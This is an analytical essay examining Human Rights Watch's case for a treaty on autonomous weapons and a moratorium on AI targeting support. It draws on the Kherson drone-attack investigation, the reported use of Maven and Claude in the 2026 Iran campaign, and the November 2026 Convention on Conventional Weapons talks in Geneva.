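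The Harpy fits the definition much better. It has no camera, can circle for up to nine hours, and dives at any enemy radar it detects. If the radar switches off, the Harpy goes back to circling. But it dates from the 1980s, so it isn't evidence that autonomy is new, and it is a poor example of AI. Bode and Watts found references to AI technologies for only two of their 24 models, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. A radar is also much easier to distinguish from civilian life than a person is, since, as Kallenborn told *The Verge*, a child in the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack.

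The briefing is about decision support, and little in it depends on this list. However, readers may cite the list as HRW's finding that five autonomous weapons are in service, which the footnote does not support. A better version would give a source for each weapon and evidence of how soldiers have used it.

### The Kherson investigation

HRW's own fieldwork in Ukraine provides far stronger evidence, but it concerns drones flown by people. *Hunted From Above* (2025), a 93-page report, covers drone attacks in Kherson, a southern city on the Dnipro river. Ukrainian forces retook the city in November 2022, and Russian forces have since held the opposite bank. HRW researchers interviewed 59 people, most of them in the city in November 2024, including 36 who had survived or witnessed drone attacks.

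The researchers also analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels affiliated with the Russian military, many filmed by the attacking drones. They matched landmarks with satellite images, estimated the time of day from shadows, and searched for earlier copies online. Specialist colleagues then reviewed each video. HRW called a video "verified" only if it could confirm the place, the time and the context.

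HRW documented at least 45 apparently deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian objects in Antonivka and Dniprovskyi, two riverside districts, between June and December 2024. City officials counted 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones in Kherson between 1 May and 16 December, a little over two casualties a day. Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December.

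The weapons were small quadcopters, many of them commercial models from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel. Operators up to 25 kilometres away watched live video and dropped grenades or landmines. On 26 August 2024, a 67-year-old man named Petro was driving home with his wife, who ran a grocery shop in Antonivka. The drone's video shows it following their white van for 500 metres before dropping a munition onto the roof above the driver's seat. Petro died in hospital. A Russian channel posted the video that evening.

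In October a drone attacked an ambulance crew and killed its doctor. The crew was answering a call about people hurt in an earlier drone strike. Human Rights Watch (2025) verified the footage of that attack too. It concluded that attacks like these, when committed with criminal intent, are war crimes, and that the campaign as a whole amounted to apparent crimes against humanity. The Russian government did not reply to its questions.

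The footage shows what the attacker saw, which HRW could not determine for the Israeli software. It often also shows how much time the operator had to look at the street. HRW had such videos to corroborate witnesses in eight of the 45 cases. In the others, it had less direct evidence of what the operator knew, though several survivors described drones that chased or hovered over them.

HRW did not study drone attacks on distinct military targets, so its figures cannot show what share of Russian drone strikes hit civilians. Ukrainian troops were stationed in both districts, and HRW often could not tell from a video whether a vehicle or house was in civilian use. The channel that posted video of an attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old woman on a bicycle, described her as a Ukrainian soldier. An operator might sincerely have mistaken her for one, but it is hard to believe that the attack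 on the ambulance was a similar mistake. HRW's press release describes the attacks as "deliberately or recklessly" carried out, which covers both possibilities.

Drone attacks on civilians continued after the investigation. UN monitors counted at least 395 people killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones across Ukraine up to April 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine*. The governor of the Kherson region said there were up to 6,500 drone strikes a week there, according to Mukhina (2026), *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*. That figure comes from one side, describes the worst weeks, and covers a much larger area than the two districts HRW studied.

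Trains have become targets as well. Ukraine's national railway counted 134 attacks on its network in January 2026 and 206 in March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian attacks on Ukraine's railways intensify, passenger trains now targets*. Railways can be lawful targets when they carry troops or weapons, but Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2026), published on 10 November, reported that drone attacks on passenger trains and other railway vehicles had killed and injured civilians. A drone sent to fixed coordinates cannot reliably hit a moving train. *Russian Attacks on Civilian Trains Surge*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, described Russian forces directing drones by real-time video link. This suggests people are choosing the trains, even if software helps with the final approach.

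### What human control did for civilians in Kherson

The operators who flew drones over Kherson met nearly every requirement of HRW's standard of meaningful human control. They understood their simple weapons, watched their targets live, and could call off an attack at any moment. Some followed people for minutes before attacking. Civilians died because of how the operators used their control, so human control alone does not protect civilians from an army willing to kill them.

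This counts against HRW's old argument that compassion might lead human troops, unlike robots, to refuse to fire on civilians. Some Russian operators may have refused, and a study of attacks would miss them. But enough operators attacked civilians to help empty half of Antonivka. The Telegram channels also published maps of "red zones", one captioned "Any vehicle in the area is a target." An operator who follows that rule is applying a very crude target profile, much as a machine would.

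It weakens HRW's overall case much less. HRW treats human control as necessary for obeying the law, which can be true even if people use that control to break it. Control also makes it easier to assign blame. The videos are powerful evidence because a person was watching and chose to attack. If software had picked out Petro's van, the operator could have blamed the program, and a prosecutor would have had to prove what the operator expected it to do.

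Autonomy could also let an army attack with more drones at once. A quadcopter of the kind used in Kherson needs someone's attention until it strikes, so the number of trained operators limits how many can attack at the same time. The governor's figure suggests that this limit is already not very restrictive, but it would barely apply to an army that could send out hundreds of drones with one order.

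Defenders of autonomous weapons can draw the opposite lesson. In a 2013 UN report that Rešlová also excerpted, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns set out their argument that these weapons should be compared with human conduct, "which is not always a very high standard". A drone programmed not to attack ambulances would have saved the doctor's life. But someone has to install that restriction and leave it on, and commanders who tolerated the attacks in Kherson had no reason to do so. The argument is stronger for armies that want to obey the law but make mistakes, and HRW's investigation contains no evidence about such armies.

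For Kherson, HRW mostly asked governments to enforce existing law through prosecutions, sanctions and help for investigators. It also asked all states to keep comprehensive flight logs of their military drones and give investigators access to the logs. Such logs from spring 2020 could show whether anyone was steering the Kargu-2s in Libya.

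## How the cases are used to argue for new rules, and the replies

HRW and the Stop Killer Robots campaign use these cases to argue that states need a treaty, because armies are already using weapons that choose their own targets and neither existing law nor military practice keeps those weapons under control. HRW argued for a treaty long before it had any cases to cite, so the cases mainly add urgency. They may also show that it is too late for the early ban HRW hoped to win.

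### Whether autonomy has arrived

Human Rights Watch (HRW) wrote its April 2025 report mostly in the conditional. It said autonomous weapons "would face serious difficulties" in meeting the legal tests for lethal force, called them a "rapidly emerging technology", and grouped loitering munitions with older weapons whose autonomy was limited. In March 2026 it still wrote that autonomous weapons "would struggle" to tell civilians from combatants. But in June it named five existing models as autonomous weapons, four of them loitering munitions, and by September it was citing "growing reports" of deployment. The sources with dates behind the June list are from 2021 and 2023, before the cautious 2025 report. HRW may have had later events in Ukraine in mind, but it cited none for those five weapons.

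Stop Killer Robots had used the present tense much earlier, in its 2021 reaction to the UN panel. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said that the technology "is here now and is being used without regulation". It quoted the panel's key sentence but cut the mention of ordinary armed drones and the "or" that leaves open which weapon attacked whom.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated on 26 March, is more reserved, describing lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development". In November, Amnesty International called such weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) similarly warns that states "must act now" to preserve human control.

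These statements are compatible, since a weapon can be in use somewhere without being widespread. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, attributes roughly this view to activists, who say armies have deployed drones that can strike independently in a few instances, but not widely. Even this claim goes a little beyond the evidence HRW has cited, which consists of a press report about the Saker Scout and an ambiguous paragraph about Libya.

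The answer also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service noted that states have never agreed on one. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets" without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Weapons like the Harpy have met that definition for decades. There is far less public evidence that armies have sent machines to search for people.

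### A treaty for weapons and a moratorium for software

HRW makes separate demands for autonomous weapons and for decision-support systems.

Human Rights Watch (HRW) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that applies in policing as well as war. The version it set out in 2025 would create a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, under regulations meant to ensure such control. This proposal is narrower than the absolute ban HRW wanted in 2012. HRW counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty.

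A drone that searches a road for anything with the heat and shape of a person would be illegal under these rules, however accurate it was. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service if its crew understood it and could switch it off. The munition that searches for grey pickup trucks is a harder case because its target profile describes a vehicle. It therefore seems to fall outside the ban on targeting people even though there is a driver inside, and the driver's safety would depend on the regulations.

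On decision support, Human Rights Watch demands in its June 2026 briefing an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" and immediate openness about how armies use AI in attacks. It wants the moratorium to last until, among other things, states stop using unreliable or unlawfully gathered data and keep systems "within the cognitive capacities of users".

The word "basis" is a problem because HRW doesn't say whether it means the sole basis for a decision or any contribution to it. If it means the sole basis, Israel could claim to comply today, since its military already says that inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for making someone a target. If it means any contribution, the moratorium would also stop analysts from using AI to sort aerial photographs for targeting. HRW also doesn't say who would decide that states had met the conditions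 for lifting the moratorium.

### Testing, speed and judgment

HRW's first argument for the moratorium is that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. The rules of war assume that attackers can foresee roughly what their methods will do. Engineers can fire a shell on a range and measure the blast. Formally verifying how a probabilistic program will behave is much harder, so they rely on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the situations it will meet. A program that recognises tanks in Ukrainian snow may do badly with lorries in a desert. HRW argued that an attacker who cannot anticipate a system's effects fails to meet the legal rules even if the attack harms no civilians. It gave no test results for any military system. Not knowing how a system will behave is a fair reason for a pause, but it wouldn't justify a permanent ban.

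The second argument for new rules concerns speed and scale. The law requires less of attackers who are short of time, but HRW argued that an army cannot choose a method that shortens the time and then use the shortage as an excuse. A headquarters that allows 30 seconds per target because its software produces so many targets does not have the excuse for skipping a check that a crew has when a missile will land in 30 seconds. This argument is the most convincing part of the briefing because it relies on existing law and would hold even if the software were accurate.

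HRW's example is Project ASGARD, a British prototype that officials said cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. The army tried it in an exercise in Estonia about four months after awarding the contract. But a faster process doesn't necessarily leave less time to check a target. If the software saves hours of passing messages between headquarters and still gives an analyst ten minutes to look at the target, civilians are no worse off.

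The third ground is that decision support can degrade human judgment. Besides automation bias, Human Rights Watch warned that officers often cannot see why a system produced a result, or that its data were incomplete. Some of this opacity is inherent in machine learning, but HRW also blamed secrecy, poor documentation and lack of training, which an army could fix without changing the software. HRW objected more fundamentally that armies are substituting statistics for qualitative judgments. A program may estimate that a strike on a radio mast will kill four civilians, but it cannot settle whether four deaths are excessive relative to the military value of destroying the mast. A commander with the estimate may still decide better than one who is guessing, provided the commander knows how rough the estimate is.

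### Iran, Maven and Claude

HRW's newest case is the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In a briefing based on press reports and American statements, HRW wrote that US forces "reportedly" used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The US military's regional command confirmed part of this in March, when it said it was using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's tempo.

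Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't show that reviewers had too little time to check each target. If 100 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target. To judge the precautions, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and how much of the work they had done before the war.

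One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek cited reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

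HRW doesn't mention Minab in its briefing. It says only that "some critics" attributed targeting errors and civilian casualties to over-reliance on AI, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. If an old record listed the Minab school as a military building, software could have passed the mistake along, but so could an officer using a paper file. Maven's logs might show what the analysts saw and whether anyone questioned it.

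Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits the day before the war began. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and soon signed a deal with OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch called the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It added that a January memo had "apparently" dropped the requirement that autonomous weapons leave their operators "appropriate levels of human judgment". Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as part of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and reported no change to it.

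HRW has good evidence that the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions, but this is not evidence that the United States has used an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limits would not have kept Claude out of the Iran campaign if officers approved the targets. The dispute does help HRW's case for law over company policy, because a supplier that can be punished for setting limits is a weak safeguard for civilians. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a US appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

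### Objections and HRW's replies

Critics can object that the Gaza tools are not autonomous weapons, so they cannot show that autonomous weapons need a treaty. HRW agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons, which is why it makes a separate demand about decision-support systems. The campaign is less careful about the distinction. After the November talks, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, because an officer approves each name. The general duty in HRW's proposed treaty might cover it, since HRW wants that duty to govern the use of force and not a particular type of system. But HRW also describes the treaty as one on autonomous weapons. Until HRW resolves this, the Gaza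 evidence supports the moratorium much better than the treaty.

A second objection is that weapons with limited autonomy have existed for decades and militaries have managed them under existing rules. HRW replies that newer systems could operate without the tight limits on older ones, covering wider areas and attacking people. The distinction is sensible, because a ship's gun that fires for a few seconds at fast incoming objects will rarely encounter a civilian, while a drone that searches a town for an hour may pass hundreds. But area and duration are matters of degree, and HRW hasn't proposed a limit for either.

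The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting could spare civilians by letting weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Human Rights Watch (HRW) replied in general terms that machines don't understand context. It thought it unlikely that an autonomous weapon could ever read people as well as a person does, which is a risky forecast given how fast AI is improving. Its examples, such as tone of voice and facial expression, also fit a police officer facing a suspect better than a gunner aiming at a radar. HRW also argues that a machine that kills people without understanding the value of a life violates their dignity, an objection that better technology would not answer. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will not find this persuasive.

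HRW's point about scale is a better reply for that reader. Suppose an army kills two civilians per strike on average and carries out 100 strikes, killing 200 civilians. Software then halves the deaths per strike but finds enough targets for 300 strikes, and 300 civilians die. If the number of strikes had stayed at 100, the software would have saved 100 lives. Greater accuracy therefore protects civilians only if the army doesn't use the extra capacity to attack much more, or if the additional attacks end the war sooner.

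Finally, the United States would rather leave controls to individual states, in line with existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Under the Pentagon's own directive, as the Congressional Research Service described it, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve a new system before development, and three before deployment. Much of this resembles the regulations HRW wants. But US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

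Human Rights Watch (2021) called existing international law "not adequate". One of its reasons has long been that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for what a machine does. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it has no explicit rule requiring a person to approve each attack or banning the use of sensors to pick out people. Whether the law is adequate depends largely on whether one wants those rules for their own sake, and more evidence from the battlefield won't settle that question.

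### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Human Rights Watch recommended in 2025 that states negotiate in a forum that decides by vote. In 2026 it still put much of its effort into the CCW, whose review conference was due in November.

An expert group first had to finish a draft text. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and said that anything less would undo their progress. The draft called for a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon. HRW also wanted a ban on systems that target people, but was willing to leave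 that for negotiations. The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, in a form that Løvold called "heavily watered-down". Three days later HRW conceded that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but called it "a sufficient foundation" for negotiations. HRW accepted less than it had demanded the week before, presumably because it cared more about a mandate to negotiate than about the draft.

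On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Bot Mutiny reported that fifty states, including France and Germany, had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. An Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

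Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drew this account from Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Russia, Turkey and Israel make four of the five weapons on HRW's June list, which broadly fits HRW's 2012 warning about invested governments.

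The supporters repeatedly made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, followed the changes in the text.

| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument" |
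| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold blamed both powers, but the objections reported from the last hours came from Russia, which opposed the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text of 21 November leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Government experts are to report back in 2028. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty.

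HRW does not appear to have published its own response by early December, but Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". When the previous review conference agreed in 2021 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, Human Rights Watch (2021) also criticized the mandate, calling it "vague", and said states could adopt a treaty through an independent process instead. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries that make most of the weapons on HRW's list probably wouldn't join.
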